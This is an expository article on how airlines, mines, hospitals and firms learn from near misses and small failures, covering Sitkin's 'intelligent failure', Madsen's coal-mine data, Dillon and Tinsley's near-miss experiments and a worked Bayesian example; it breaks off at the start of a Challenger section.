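# Organizational learning from small failures and near misses

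## What near misses and small failures are

Organizational learning from small failures and near misses means using minor mishaps, and events that nearly became disasters, to prevent serious accidents. Airlines, railways, hospitals and other operators of dangerous systems do this, and most of the research comes from transport and health care. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now also want to use the minor failures of current systems to prepare for serious ones.

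Studying near misses and small failures gives an organization more to learn from as its operations become safer and accidents become rarer. In 1929 commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents, roughly one for every million miles flown, according to a review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* on the LSE blog. At that rate modern traffic would produce over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. In 2016 scheduled US airlines completed their sixth year in a row without a fatality. Accident rates also fell at individual airlines. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces figures in which American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86. Northwest's rate for 1976–82 was zero, so for seven years its managers had no accident of their own to study. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) describes the industry as becoming a victim of its own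 success, because people who learn only from rare events have few chances to learn.

Fatal crashes are too rare for an airline to learn much from them alone. Haunschild and Sullivan put the rate at about one in three million flights. If one airline flies half a million flights a year at that risk, and a competitor flies as many at a risk of one in two million, the safer airline should expect 1.7 fatal accidents over ten years and the riskier one 2.5. But if accidents strike independently, the safer airline still has about an even chance of two or more, and the riskier one has better than a one-in-four chance of one or none. Managers could not tell from a decade of crash statistics which of the two airlines they were running.

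*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for organizations when history "is not generous with experience". An organization can experience a rare event more richly, drawing many observations from a single crash, or it can simulate experience it has not had. Near misses are useful for the second strategy because they let people study a disaster that is not in the sample, hence the "or fewer" in the title. An organization has to agree on what an event meant and also be right about it, but March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither. Being right is difficult with a single event, because a wrong explanation can be as easy to agree on as a true one.

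*Experiencing the Improbable* distinguishes between treating rare events as probabilities, which analysts calculate from frequencies, and treating them as occasions to make sense of something unusual. Anyone who only counts frequencies gets one data point from a crash. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing March, recommends treating such an event as a detailed story instead.

### Errors, failures, accidents and incidents

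Much of the literature uses "error" and "failure" interchangeably, but a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, distinguishes them. An error is a task or routine that someone carries out incorrectly, as when a train driver exceeds the speed limit or a nurse gives a patient the wrong medication. A failure is an undesired outcome, such as the train crashing or the patient dying. Errors often don't lead to failures, and a failure can occur without an error.

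US aviation rules sort events by their consequences. In the regulation that Haunschild and Sullivan quote, an accident is an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An incident is any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations".

A small failure, or small loss, is an undesired outcome that really occurred but whose cost was modest. In 1995 severe turbulence seriously injured a flight attendant on a Delta flight. The pilot had given notice that everyone should be seated, and the attendant was not. This was grave for the person concerned and small beside the loss of an aircraft. (The management scholar Sim Sitkin went further and made a case for seeking out modest losses deliberately, as "intelligent failures".)

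A near miss causes no loss. On January 11, 2025, a Delta Airbus A330 flew dangerously close to a United Boeing 737 on the approach to Phoenix, as the law firm Kreindler recounts. Both aircraft landed safely, but the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, still investigated. The legal categories rank this encounter and the turbulence injury oddly for anyone who wants to learn from them. The injury is an accident, while the Phoenix encounter, which put two airliners at risk, fits only the definition of an incident, because the classification depends first on actual harm rather than potential harm.

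A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance. In the tables of the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a near midair collision counts as critical if chance, rather than a pilot's action, kept the aircraft apart; a separation of less than 100 feet would qualify. A milder class covers encounters that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted, usually with less than 500 feet between the aircraft. Another covers encounters in which a collision was improbable whatever the pilots did. The role of chance matters because an evasive turn is evidence that one safeguard worked after others had failed, while an 80-foot gap that nobody arranged is evidence of luck.

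Some authors define near misses without reference to chance. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* uses a common definition, in which a near-miss error is an unintended and potentially preventable deviation from goals or standards that has a neutral outcome. This covers many harmless slips. Dahlin and colleagues note that near misses are harder to report because it is difficult to say what counts as one.

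Near misses and small failures are attractive to study because there are so many of them. The nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, a study of near-miss reporting outside medicine, lists advantages of near misses over adverse events, including their greater frequency, which allows quantitative analysis, and fewer barriers to collecting data. Errors are even more common. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), a university press release, cites studies in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. Dahlin and colleagues cite an older analysis that found an error in the cockpit at least every four minutes. At that rate, almost every flight would include an error, so the two figures must use different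 thresholds. Neither figure measures how many of these errors nearly killed someone.

### When the outcome misleads

People usually infer the quality of a process from its result. Dahlin and colleagues recommend judging separately whether people carried out the process correctly and whether they got the outcome they wanted, which gives four combinations.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
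| **Correct process** | Ordinary success: a driver obeys every signal and the train arrives. | Spurious failure: surgeons operate well and the patient dies. |
| **Faulty process** | Spurious success: a driver falls asleep and misses a signal, but no other train is on the line. | Ordinary failure: a driver falls asleep, misses a signal and hits another train. |

Both drivers fell asleep, and only the position of another train determined whether there was a collision. The driver who avoided one may conclude that being tired at work is not so dangerous. Most near misses are spurious successes. Small failures belong in the right-hand column, but the loss alone is not enough to tell whether the process behind it was faulty.

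A spurious success misleads people because it rewards the error. The less often an error causes harm, the more readily people accept it and the less reason they see to correct it. This can produce normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from standards because it has not yet caused harm. Organizations may also fail to learn from harmless errors elsewhere. Dahlin and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear firms, which did not learn from such errors when they had experienced similar ones themselves. Many people also mistake near misses for proof of safety.

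A spurious failure sends people looking for a fault that does not exist. They may replace a good routine with a worse one, or blame whoever was closest to the event. According to the review, the sociologist Charles Perrow found that investigators had attributed 70 to 80 percent of a set of industrial accidents to operator error, while a re-examination put the share at 30 to 40 percent. Staff who expect unfair blame trust their managers less and report fewer of their real errors. Hospital staff have to accept that very sick patients often die despite correct treatment, and they can then come to accept deaths that an error did cause.

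An invented example shows how strong the distortion can be. Of 10,000 operations, 1,000 contain an error that raises the chance of failure from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The operations with the error then produce about 10 failures, and the other 9,000 produce about 9. Someone who studies only the failures will find no error behind nearly half of them, and someone who watches the errors will see 99 in 100 turn out well, so neither would easily discover that the error is by far the most important thing to fix.

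Dahlin and colleagues use this noise to explain why some industries learn faster than others. They compare a 50 percent fall in the risk of dying in a car accident over 25 years, and a 70 percent fall in the risk of train accidents, with a reported 350 percent rise in the risk of dying from a hospital error. The hospital figure is unreliable because, as they acknowledge, part of the rise comes from new definitions and better measurement. They therefore rely only on the weaker claim that hospitals improved little or not at all. Their explanation is also still a proposal, because researchers have almost no information on how often a correct process ends badly and so cannot compare the rates of these spurious failures in hospitals and railways. The remedy is less speculative. Investigators who look for errors whatever the outcome do not depend on luck to find them, and Dahlin and colleagues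 credit transport agencies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board with sustaining this practice.

### From an event to a lasting change

Dahlin and colleagues define learning from failure as a process in which people identify errors or failures, analyze them to find their causes, and search for and implement solutions that prevent similar ones. In an organization, the person who sees an event often cannot remove its cause, so someone has to report it to a person who can. The solution also has to stay in use after the people who devised it have left. Organizational learning therefore has five steps: notice, report, interpret, repair, and retain. If any step fails, the organization may not improve.

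*Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that nurses noticed near misses and told one another about them on the messaging service WeChat to keep colleagues alert. Most of those interviewed said they never reported near misses at the unit level, and the unit had no systematic plan for analyzing them. Individual nurses became more careful, but the hospital gained no record that anyone could consult later.

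People can misinterpret a failure even when everyone knows what happened. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents the airline had within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. Each accident looked like one person's mistake until the airline considered them together and identified a shared cause, a culture that prized on-time departure and had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics.

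Repair means changing the cause of a failure, and an organization can diagnose the cause correctly without changing it. After the Air France Concorde crash of 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made changes to the aircraft's water deflector that British Airways had recommended in 1995.

Organizations differ most from individuals in the last step, retention. Levitt and March (1988) argue that behavior in an organization is based on routines, which are based on interpretations of the past. A lesson that never enters a routine can be lost when the people who learned it leave. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, discusses the safety writer Trevor Kletz's complaint that organizations have no memory, so accidents recur even though inquiries repeatedly recommend ways to prevent them. Dahlin and colleagues add that attention to safety fades after a failure as profit and other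 goals regain priority. Better brakes or a changed procedure will survive that shift more easily than a resolution to be careful.

The same review groups the influences on learning under three conditions. Opportunity is having information about failures and time to analyze it. Motivation is the willingness to invest attention and resources in reducing failures. Ability is the skill and knowledge to find the causes of failures and use them to make changes that work. Israeli fighter crews, for example, improved their ability by watching cockpit footage after each mission and comparing it with what they remembered, which showed them how imprecisely they had perceived events in flight.

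It remains unclear how the three conditions combine, because most studies test only one or two at a time. But the reviewers conclude that deliberate learning cannot happen without motivation. One of their cases is a large European telecommunications firm that suffered 14 strategic failures and learned from none of them. Its managers had ample opportunity to learn, but they expected that admitting failure would damage their careers, and they attributed the losses to outside causes. Motivation is a problem with near misses for a different reason. There is plenty of information to examine, but the good outcome removes the most obvious reason to examine it.

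## Sitkin's case for small losses

A small loss gives people a reason to investigate, which a near miss often does not. Sim Sitkin argued that organizations should arrange to have some losses while they are still small, and in *Learning Through Failure* (1992) he called this "the strategy of small losses". According to the training association ATD, Sitkin had noticed that most organizations try to engineer failure out of their work, and so miss the chance to find weaknesses before small failures grow into catastrophes.

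### Why success is not enough

Sitkin begins with the benefits and drawbacks of success. People who repeat a procedure that works become reliable at it. But when a result matches expectations, nobody has a reason to examine how it came about, so attention drops. People also look for alternatives mainly when they are dissatisfied, so a successful organization searches less. Over time it keeps the procedures that worked and drops the others, which leaves it with fewer options when conditions change.

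Research on companies fits this description. NYU Stern's lecture slides *Success and failure in cognitive learning* list inertia, inattention and insularity among the effects of long success, and cite a finding that firms take fewer types of competitive action after periods of high revenue. That finding is about market behavior, such as varying prices, which differs from safety work, such as an airline checking its procedures.

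A study of British fertility clinics comes closer. According to Dahlin and colleagues, private clinics could choose to accept only patients with good prognoses, while public clinics had to take everyone, so they began with more failed treatments. The public clinics then improved faster and became better at treating any patient. The reviewers attribute this to the harder cases, which gave staff more to work out. Clinics that start with more failures also have more room to improve, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failing. It does show that an organization can protect its success rate by avoiding the cases it would learn most from.

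### Why the size of the loss matters

An invented example shows what Sitkin expected from failures of different sizes. A railway depot decides to inspect a component every eight weeks instead of every six, and tries the new interval on two locomotives first.

Suppose the component fails in the yard and delays a freight train by an hour. The delay is annoying enough that the depot manager wants to know what happened. The mechanics know what they changed, they have the broken part, and nobody will lose a job for admitting that eight weeks was too long. They look for another way to save inspection time, and they get some practice in handling a breakdown. The hour's delay therefore increases attention, search and variety.

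Now suppose the component fails on a passenger train and people die. The depot has far stronger reasons to investigate, but its staff also have reasons to protect themselves. Lawyers advise them to say little, managers stress that the interval was within the rules, and the company falls back on its most familiar procedures. Sitkin expected large failures to provoke this kind of defensiveness. It may be worse among senior staff. *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)* (Cannon and Edmondson, 2005) cites research on major corporate failures in which senior executives blamed outside causes more than junior staff did.

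In the third version, a mechanic finds the component slightly more worn than usual, replaces it and goes home. This may be the most useful of the three events because it reveals the problem before anything breaks, but it is too trivial for anyone to pursue. Companies can also ignore losses that they could easily have noticed. Cannon and Edmondson describe how the toy company Mattel, under Jill Barad, missed its earnings guidance four quarters in a row without acknowledging it.

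Sitkin's claim therefore applies only to losses large enough to get attention and small enough that people can discuss them honestly. These limits vary between organizations, so an hour's delay that goes unnoticed on one railway might start an inquiry on another.

Even a loss of the right size may not produce search. *Success and failure in behavioral learning*, a companion set of slides from NYU Stern, summarizes research in which failures tended to stop a behavior without replacing it. The depot could return to six weeks without investigating why the part wore out. This is one reason Sitkin attached conditions to the failures he recommended.

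### Five conditions for an intelligent failure

An intelligent failure, in Sitkin's sense, meets five conditions, and the strategy scholar Rita McGrath gives the reasons for them. *Strategies for Learning from Failure* (Edmondson, 2011) gives the example of a pilot project at the design firm IDEO, which can be tested against each condition. IDEO tried advising a mattress company on innovation strategy, a new service for the firm. The project failed at its specific goal but taught IDEO what to change.

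| Condition | Reason | IDEO's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | When something goes wrong, people know why. | IDEO set up the project to try out the service. |
| Uncertain outcome | If people could have known the answer beforehand, the failure adds nothing. | The service was new to the firm. |
| Modest scale | The failure does not become a catastrophe. | IDEO worked with one client and deliberately did not announce the service. |
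| Quick response | Little time passes between the result and its interpretation. | IDEO used the result to change the service and went on offering it. |
| Familiar enough domain | People know enough to make sense of the result. | IDEO already worked on innovation for clients. |

The pilot fits the conditions for an intelligent failure well, although the client presumably felt the loss more than IDEO did. Strategic innovation services later brought in more than a third of IDEO's revenue, but the pilot would have met the same conditions even if the service had never sold.

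NC State ERM Initiative's *Design to Embrace Failures*, a summary of an article by McGrath, recommends that planners decide in advance what would count as failure and test no more than one major uncertainty at a time. If the railway depot had changed its supplier as well as its inspection interval, the mechanics would not have known from a broken component which change to reverse.

Some evidence also supports the condition about familiarity. In *Learning to learn from failures*, Desai (2016) studied a panel of railroad companies and found strong support for the idea that operating experience affects an organization's ability to learn from failure. An organization entering a completely new field may therefore learn little from its first failures, even if it limits them carefully.

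An event can meet most of Sitkin's conditions and still be a disaster. In 2014 a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up on a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. The company had planned the flight, the outcome was uncertain, and the people involved knew their field, but the loss was not modest. Chai, Doshi and Silvestri (2022) found that people in the space industry used their interpretations of the crash to uphold or challenge the company's legitimacy. Sitkin would expect roughly this kind of dispute after a large failure, though engineers can learn from a wreck while others argue about what it means.

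### From intelligent failure to three kinds of failure

Cannon and Edmondson made Sitkin's idea part of a larger program. They define failure as any deviation from expected results, including both avoidable mistakes and the bad outcomes of reasonable risks. In their account, organizations need to identify failures, analyze them, and experiment deliberately. Sitkin's planned losses are a form of deliberate experiment. Identification and analysis apply to failures that nobody chose. Cannon and Edmondson argue that organizations reliably set up commissions after catastrophes but chronically neglect the everyday failures that gave early warning.

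Reward systems can discourage deliberate experiments. Bank of America tested new ideas in some of its operating branches and set a target failure rate of 30 percent, reasoning that a branch where everything worked was trying only safe ideas. Employees remained reluctant to experiment until management changed the reward systems. Rewards had still depended mostly on routine performance, so employees who experimented as the bank asked would have lost out.

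Edmondson later divided failures into three kinds. Preventable failures occur in predictable operations, when people know the right procedure but depart from it. Checklists are a typical remedy. Complex failures arise in inherently uncertain work, such as emergency triage or running a nuclear plant. Small process failures are inevitable in such work, and most serious accidents happen when several of them go unnoticed and combine. Intelligent failures occur at the frontier of knowledge, where nobody could have known the answer beforehand. Edmondson objects to calling this last kind "trial and error", because "error" implies there was a correct answer.

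A near miss in routine operations is usually a preventable failure that happened to cause no harm. For example, a train driver who sleeps through a signal on an empty line has broken a procedure that everyone knows to be right. A near miss that came from several small lapses in a crowded system, such as a busy airspace, is closer to a complex failure. Neither kind is an intelligent failure, because nobody planned it.

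Sitkin's argument therefore applies only partly to near misses. A near miss does little harm, so it meets the condition of modest scale, and a good organization can respond to it quickly. But investigators have to reconstruct what happened, because nobody set up a test and recorded the starting point. A manager can reasonably reward a team for a well-designed trial that failed, but the driver who napped deserves credit only for telling someone about it.

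### Do organizations learn more from larger accidents?

Sitkin's preference for modest losses conflicts with some of the statistical evidence. In their review of the field, Dahlin and colleagues conclude that recent, costly or highly visible accidents reduce later accidents the most. Their evidence on cost comes from a study of coal mining, and their evidence on visibility comes from a study of responses to crises that they apply to railways.

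*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) analyzed fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The data came from the federal mine safety agency and included 938 fatal incidents at 20,864 mines, according to a summary by BYU, Madsen's university. Madsen estimated how an accident changed a mine's chance of a later fatal accident.

| Earlier accident | Change in the chance of a fatal accident at that mine | How long it lasted |
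|---|---|---|
| Fatal | About 85 percent lower | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth year |
| Minor | 7 percent lower | One year |

A fatal accident also reduced the chance of another at any US mine by about 2.5 to 3 percent.

The 85 percent figure is probably based on few events. Madsen notes that a mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years, a chance of 0.4 percent a year. If the mines had all carried that average risk, the 938 accidents would have led to only seven or eight repeat accidents within two years, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably more dangerous than average, so more repeats would be expected, but the direction of the effect is still more certain than its exact size.

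At average risk, the 85 percent reduction for two years after a fatal accident prevents about 0.0068 fatal accidents at the mine, and the 7 percent reduction for one year after a minor accident prevents about 0.00028. One fatal accident therefore has the effect of about 24 minor ones, or about 40 if its influence fades evenly until the fifth year. But minor accidents are far more common, and no mine operator would choose a death over two dozen minor accidents for what the mine might learn. Sitkin's strategy depends on small losses teaching enough to justify their harm, which is possible even when a single large loss has more effect.

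Dahlin and colleagues cite Desai's *Mass Media and Massive Failures* (2011) on visibility. They report that organizations invest more in reducing risk when an accident gets more press attention, and give the example of a train line installing new track. This result concerns spending, so it cannot be compared with Madsen's percentages. Desai himself says he studied organizations' efforts to defend their field after a crisis at another firm. Those efforts depended on how similar the two firms were and on how much attention outsiders paid to related issues.

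If new track counts as one of these efforts, Sitkin's contrast between defence and learning is too sharp, because a railway that replaces its rails to calm its critics still improves them. Business and Management INK's *The Impact of Media Information* (2011) presents another paper by Desai, which found that media coverage after failures in a field can influence how organizations allocate resources. Coverage of other organizations sometimes mattered more than coverage of the firm itself.

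However, Dahlin and colleagues also report that heavier media coverage of near misses involving air traffic controllers reduced how much organizations learned from earlier ones.

### What the evidence does to Sitkin's claim

Madsen's results contradict a strong version of Sitkin's argument, in which large failures make organizations defensive instead of helping them learn. Mines became safer after deaths, at least for a while. People were evidently somewhat defensive, since Madsen recommends that investigators focus less on punishing people and more on finding out what happened, but safety still improved.

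The weak effect of minor accidents is easier to reconcile with Sitkin, who expected people to ignore losses that are too small. Minor injuries are common in mining, and many probably fall below his lower limit. Similarly, strategy+business summarizes research in which organizations learned from failures but were poor at finding new knowledge in small failures or near misses. Comparing only minor and fatal accidents cannot show whether the effect peaks between them, so a real test of Sitkin's claim would also need a middle group of nonfatal losses serious enough to alarm a mine's managers. If the effect rose from minor accidents to this group and then fell for fatal ones, he would be right about both limits.

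Madsen also measured what mines did with their minor accidents, and he concluded that they may have been able to do much more. He recommended that organizations try to learn more from such accidents. Two hospital cases in Cannon and Edmondson show that an organization can start paying attention to smaller failures. At Minneapolis Children's Hospital, Julie Morath's safety committee extended its formal event studies from major accidents to small near misses. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente, Kim Adcock collected years of mammogram readings, in which even expert readers miss or misjudge 10 to 15 percent, and gave each radiologist individual feedback. A radiologist's record over several years is harder to dismiss as bad luck than a single misreading.

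The lesson mines take from a death may also differ from the one Sitkin wanted organizations to take from a trial. Madsen's data could not show why mines improved, but he suggested that a death reminds miners to follow procedures they already have. He linked the later fading of the improvement to staff turnover of 37 percent a year. If he is right, fatal accidents mostly restored vigilance, which declined as the people who remembered the accidents left. A planned small failure is supposed to supply new knowledge that the organization can write into a procedure.

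Dahlin and colleagues describe a study in which banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from actual failures. People forget a bank that fails and disappears, but when a bank barely survives, others can also see how it recovered. This supports an upper limit on the size of useful losses, though one much higher than Sitkin had in mind, since a near-bankruptcy is hardly a small loss.

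The evidence on size supports Sitkin's lower limit well but weakens the case for his upper one. It doesn't test his main recommendation, because the mine accidents were unplanned.

### Failing on purpose where people can be hurt

Bank customers can tolerate a failed experiment with a new counter service, but patients and passengers have not agreed to be harmed so that a hospital or an airline can learn. An expected benefit to later patients is not enough to justify harming the current one, and a target failure rate of 30 percent would be indefensible in surgery. The condition that failures be modest in scale already rules out many such experiments, but people have to judge the scale in advance, and the actual loss can far exceed the one they planned for, as it did in Virgin Galactic's test flight.

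The usual reply is to keep the failure and remove the victim. A pilot who crashes a simulator loses some time and perhaps some pride. Engineers can test a component until it breaks on a bench, and a hospital team can practice an emergency on a mannequin. (AI developers hope to limit losses in a related way when they release a model to a few users first.)

Experiments on training support the reply. Dahlin and colleagues describe a comparison between error management training, in which trainees make mistakes and use them as exercises, and training designed to prevent mistakes. Trainees who were allowed to make errors coped better with new problems and controlled their emotions better. The benefit was greater for people with higher cognitive ability and more openness to experience.

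Review matters as well as practice. In a laboratory study, people improved more when they reviewed both their successes and failures than when they reviewed failures alone. In a follow-up experiment, people who had just succeeded improved most when the review focused on what they had done wrong. This suggests that a simulator drill doesn't have to end in failure to be useful. But these studies measured how individuals performed on set tasks, so they don't show that an organization that runs many drills has fewer serious accidents.

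A test can also be too safe to be informative. Edmondson describes a telecommunications company that piloted a new internet service on a small scale, with expert staff and customers who were good with technology. The pilot succeeded. The company then launched the service everywhere and missed 75 percent of its commitments, because it had never tried the service with ordinary staff and customers. The pilot was planned and modest in scale, but its designers had removed most of the uncertainty. Simulators and drills carry the same risk when they omit what makes the real event difficult, such as a tired crew, missing equipment or a second alarm.

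Drills therefore resolve the ethical objection only for failures that someone has thought to include. Designers can't build an engine fault into a simulator if no engineer has imagined it, so operators will first meet that fault in ordinary service, where no one has planned the test or limited the loss.

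## When a near miss is read as proof of safety

When an unforeseen fault appears in ordinary service and does no harm, the organization gets a warning it could not have gotten from a drill, but people often take the event as good news. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) ran a series of experiments on this mistake in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They expected managers to count a near miss as a success, feel safer because of it, and then take larger risks.

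### Rating a lucky manager

In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in mission success, a near miss or failure. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, who did the coal mine study, later retold the story in the *Harvard Business Review*. A fictional manager named Chris is short of time before launching an unmanned spacecraft, so Chris skips a peer review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw. In one version the spacecraft works. In another the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the craft happens to face the sun at an angle that lets it keep transmitting data. In the third, the craft happens to face the sun at the wrong angle and NASA loses the mission.

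Participants gave the manager similar ratings after the near miss and after the success, but significantly different ones after the failure. The NASA staff showed the same pattern as the students, so working on real missions did not prevent the mistake.

Chris made the same decisions every time, so anyone rating only the decisions should have given the same rating every time. Taken alone, the result could mean that people judged the failure too harshly, not that they judged the near miss too leniently. But the near miss showed that the flaw was real, and the success did not. People who read about the near miss therefore had better grounds for criticizing the skipped investigation than people who read about the success, but they made little use of them and treated the near miss as an ordinary success.

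Dillon and Tinsley suggest that organizations and their managers lose a chance to learn when managers aren't held accountable for near misses. But a manager who expects a bad rating for a near miss has a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Calculated risk and felt risk

In a second set of studies, participants made the risky choice themselves, as operators of a Mars rover. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, and the near-miss group read an extra paragraph about near misses. The materials also included a simulation, with payoffs for the students, in which participants entered each day's operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. People with the near-miss information were more inclined to choose the riskier option.

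This choice could be reasonable. Someone who hears that a rover came through earlier danger unharmed has learned something about how tough rovers are, and may lower their estimate of the chance of a breakdown. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability in proportion to how well each explanation predicted the new evidence. If participants were doing this, the near-miss effect would be an example of learning from experience.

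Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not account for their results. They distinguish calculated risk, the probability a person works out from the figures, from felt risk, the person's sense of how dangerous the situation is. After a near miss, felt risk fell, but people did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. A participant could give the same odds of a broken wheel as before, worry less about it, and drive on.

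In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Robin Dillon, writing as Dillon-Merrill, describes how people who live in the path of hurricanes make different decisions from the same facts about costs and probabilities, depending on the near misses they have had. She believes that a near miss changes how people perceive the danger and its consequences, not how likely they think the event is. If she is right, a manager can't correct the mistake by giving people better numbers.

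The effect is better established than its cause. Dillon and Tinsley speculated that felt risk comes from associative thinking and calculated risk from following rules. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) proposes base-rate neglect as an explanation, meaning that people give too little weight to general statistics and too much to the details of a particular case. Kirshner ran four studies to test whether people who think about an event in concrete detail are more prone to base-rate neglect after a near miss. The two explanations are compatible, since a person can know a statistic and still give it too little weight. Kirshner's work is also useful because it comes from outside the small group of researchers who did most of the experiments on near misses.

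Those experiments mostly asked people about imaginary missions and storms. An organization has records, procedures and specialists, which might correct an individual's false sense of safety or might pass it on. (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley have also studied near misses in the records of real airlines, as Georgetown University reports.)

### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

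Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near miss can make people less or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take fewer precautions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more. The researchers call the first a resilient near miss, because the system appears to have withstood the hazard, and the second a vulnerable near miss, because the system appears to have nearly failed.

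Suppose a hurricane passes over a street and brings down a large tree, which lands in an empty driveway. One resident tells a newcomer that the storm passed directly over the street and damaged none of the houses. Another says the tree landed where the children usually play. Both statements are true, but the newcomer is likely to prepare for the next hurricane only after hearing the second.

Tinsley and colleagues found this pattern in three settings: households deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling with a storm approaching. The pattern held across groups of participants with different levels of expertise in such hazards.

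Other wells in the Gulf of Mexico had minor blowouts before the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which killed 11 people. Tinsley and colleagues treat these blowouts as near misses in which chance prevented something worse. They exclude crises that someone averted by a heroic last-minute effort, such as a pilot's evasive turn, so their results don't show how people respond to those.

In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about a prior near miss with no damage, told others about one with conspicuous bad consequences, and told a third group nothing about earlier storms. People who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the other groups. The comparison with the group that heard nothing is more important because it shows that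 hearing about the harmless near miss reduced protection. A difference between the two near-miss groups could have arisen just because hearing about damage frightens people.

In the same experiment, near misses did not change participants' general attitude to risk, but people who had escaped without visible damage were more optimistic and took less protective action. The earlier paper *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) had described the error as mistaking good fortune for resilience.

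Wording may not be the only thing that reverses the effect. A vulnerable near miss often comes with additional facts, such as damage next door, which is evidence about the storm. Dillon-Merrill acknowledges that highlighting the possible harm adds information. People who prepare after hearing this information may be reasoning well, and the experiments do not show how much of the change comes from the new facts and how much from the wording.

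Field evidence is also less alarming than the experiments. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina and some residents evacuated, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied what people did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They found no "cry wolf" effect, and the premature evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in decisions about Fran. An unnecessary evacuation is a false alarm as well as a near miss, so the comparison with the experiments is imperfect. Still, the study shows that a harmless outcome does not always lead people to drop their precautions in a real storm.

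### When reassurance is justified

A near miss can be good evidence of safety. If a barrier stops a hazard, an observer should have more confidence in the barrier. But it is a mistake to draw only this conclusion, because the event is also evidence that hazards reach the barrier.

Take a barrier that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong barrier lets through 1 hazard in 100, and a weak one lets through 1 in 2. Hazards occur in about 1 of every 100 operations. The average chance that a hazard gets through is

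0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.255, or 25.5%.

Multiplying by the hazard rate gives the total risk per operation:

0.01 × 0.255 = 0.00255, or about 0.26%.

Now one hazard arrives and the barrier stops it. A strong barrier would do this 99% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the barrier is strong becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.495 ÷ 0.745 = 0.664, or about 66%.

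The chance that the next hazard gets through falls to

0.664 × 0.01 + 0.336 × 0.50 = 0.174, or 17.4%.

If nothing else has changed, the total risk falls from 0.26% to 0.17%, and the operators are right to feel safer. But suppose the event also shows them that hazards are more common than they thought, and they raise their estimate from 1 to 3 per 100 operations. The total risk is then

0.03 × 0.174 = 0.0052, or about 0.52%.

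The operation now looks twice as dangerous, even though the barrier looks better than before. The added confidence in the barrier offsets an increase of up to about 46 percent in the estimated hazard rate (25.5 / 17.4 ≈ 1.46), and any larger increase raises the total risk.

The estimate also depends on the details of the event. If the hazard missed by luck and never reached the barrier, the operators have learned nothing about the barrier and should keep the figure of 25.5%. A barrier can also be damaged while stopping a hazard. Suppose that a weak barrier is scorched in half the cases where it holds, and a strong one in 1 case in 20. A scorched barrier that held is then probably weak, and its chance of failure next time rises to about 42%.

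| What the operators have seen | Chance that the next hazard gets through | Estimated hazards per 100 operations | Total risk per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25.5% | 1 | 0.26% |
| Barrier stops a hazard, hazard rate as expected | 17.4% | 1 | 0.17% |
| Barrier stops a hazard, hazard rate higher than expected | 17.4% | 3 | 0.52% |
| Hazard misses by luck, hazard rate higher than expected | 25.5% | 3 | 0.77% |
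| Barrier stops a hazard but is scorched, hazard rate higher than expected | 41.9% | 3 | 1.26% |

In the bottom row, the total risk is nearly five times what the operators started with, and again nobody got hurt. Someone who looks only at outcomes would treat the last four rows as the same event.

Repeated success can justify confidence. Ignoring scorch marks, if the barrier stops three hazards in a row and the estimated hazard rate stays at 3 per 100 operations, the chance that the next hazard gets through drops to about 6.6% and the total risk drops to 0.20%, below its starting level. This reasoning holds only if later hazards resemble the ones the barrier has already stopped, so a seal's success on three warm days doesn't show that it will hold on a freezing one.

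### Challenger

A record that counts only successes and failures leaves out these distinctions. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, points out that a program with several near misses can look more reliable on such a record than a consistently healthy program with one unusual failure. In January 1986 the space shuttle had flown 24 times and returned its crew safely every time.

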